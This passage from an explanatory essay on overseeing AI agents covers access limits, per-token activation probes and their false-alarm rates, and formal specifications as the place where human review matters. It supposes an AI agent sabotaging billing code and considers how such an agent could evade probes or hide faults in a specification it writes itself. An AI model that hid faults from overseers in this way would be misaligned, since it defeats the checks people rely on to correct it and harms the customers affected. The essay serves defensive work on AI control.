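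Limits on access reduce the harm a fault can do, though they don't detect it. If the billing agent has no access to the payment system, none of its 900 steps can move money, including those that no monitor reads. But the code it delivers will later run with access to payments. The company can limit that code as well, for example by having the bank refuse any transfer to an account outside an approved list that the software can't change. A line that sends money to an account that isn't on the list will then fail wherever it is in the code, but the limit won't stop a line that overcharges every customer by a euro.

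The limits also have to work, and they may not, as when some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were accidentally connected to the internet. An overseer who relies on a limit should regularly try to break it.

### Detectors that read every token

For each token, a probe multiplies the numbers in the model's internal activations by fixed weights and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

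Here the h's are the activations, and developers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for examples of the behaviour they want to catch. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation, and it can score every token of a long trajectory, including parts a reader might skim. This makes probes suitable as a first layer of monitoring, which is how OpenAI uses them.

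A probe that applies the same formula to every token may still detect faults less well in some places, because the activations may carry a weaker signal there. False alarms also add up, as they do for a monitor that judges each step separately, but a log has far more tokens than steps. For 90 percent of harmless 500,000-token logs to pass without a flag, the probe could wrongly flag only about one token in 4.7 million, assuming its errors are independent. Averaging the scores over the whole log would reduce false alarms, but 200 suspicious tokens would make up only 0.04 percent of the tokens averaged.

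A probe's error rates can also change completely with the kind of fault, as they did for the probe Wen and colleagues trained. If a model doesn't represent a fault as harmful, its activations may contain nothing for the probe to find. If developers penalized a model in training whenever the probe raised a flag, training would favour faults the probe misses, even without any intent to evade it.

### The specification needs the attention

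Formal proofs leave people much less to read. The table compares the lines that programs checked with the lines that people still have to check carefully.

| Work | Checked by programs | Dependent on people |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | about 20, plus definitions already in Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | about 5,600 |
| Signal's core protections | 3 to 6.5 million | 26,000 |

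At ten seconds a line, carefully reading the first would take a few minutes, the second 16 hours, and the third about nine working days. Tests shift attention in the same way to the list of expected results, and access limits shift it to the list of permissions. Probes are an exception, because people can't read a probe's weights, so they have to judge it by its error rates.

A saboteur who can't hide anything in the proof would try the specification. If the same agent writes the program, the specification and the proof, the kernel checks only that the three are consistent. People therefore have to write the specification themselves, or read it as if an adversary had written it. The specification is 26,000 lines long, more than six times the length of the billing change, and reviewers will probably read its last files less carefully too. An overseer could plant test items to find out where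 reviewers miss things, by weakening clauses in different parts of the specification and counting how many of the changes they notice in each part.

A specification is useful because it changes much less often than the work it governs. If the agent rebuilt the billing software every month, each version would have thousands of new lines, but the rule about where payments go would stay the same. The engineer could spend a week on that rule and its definitions, and reread them only when somebody proposed a change.
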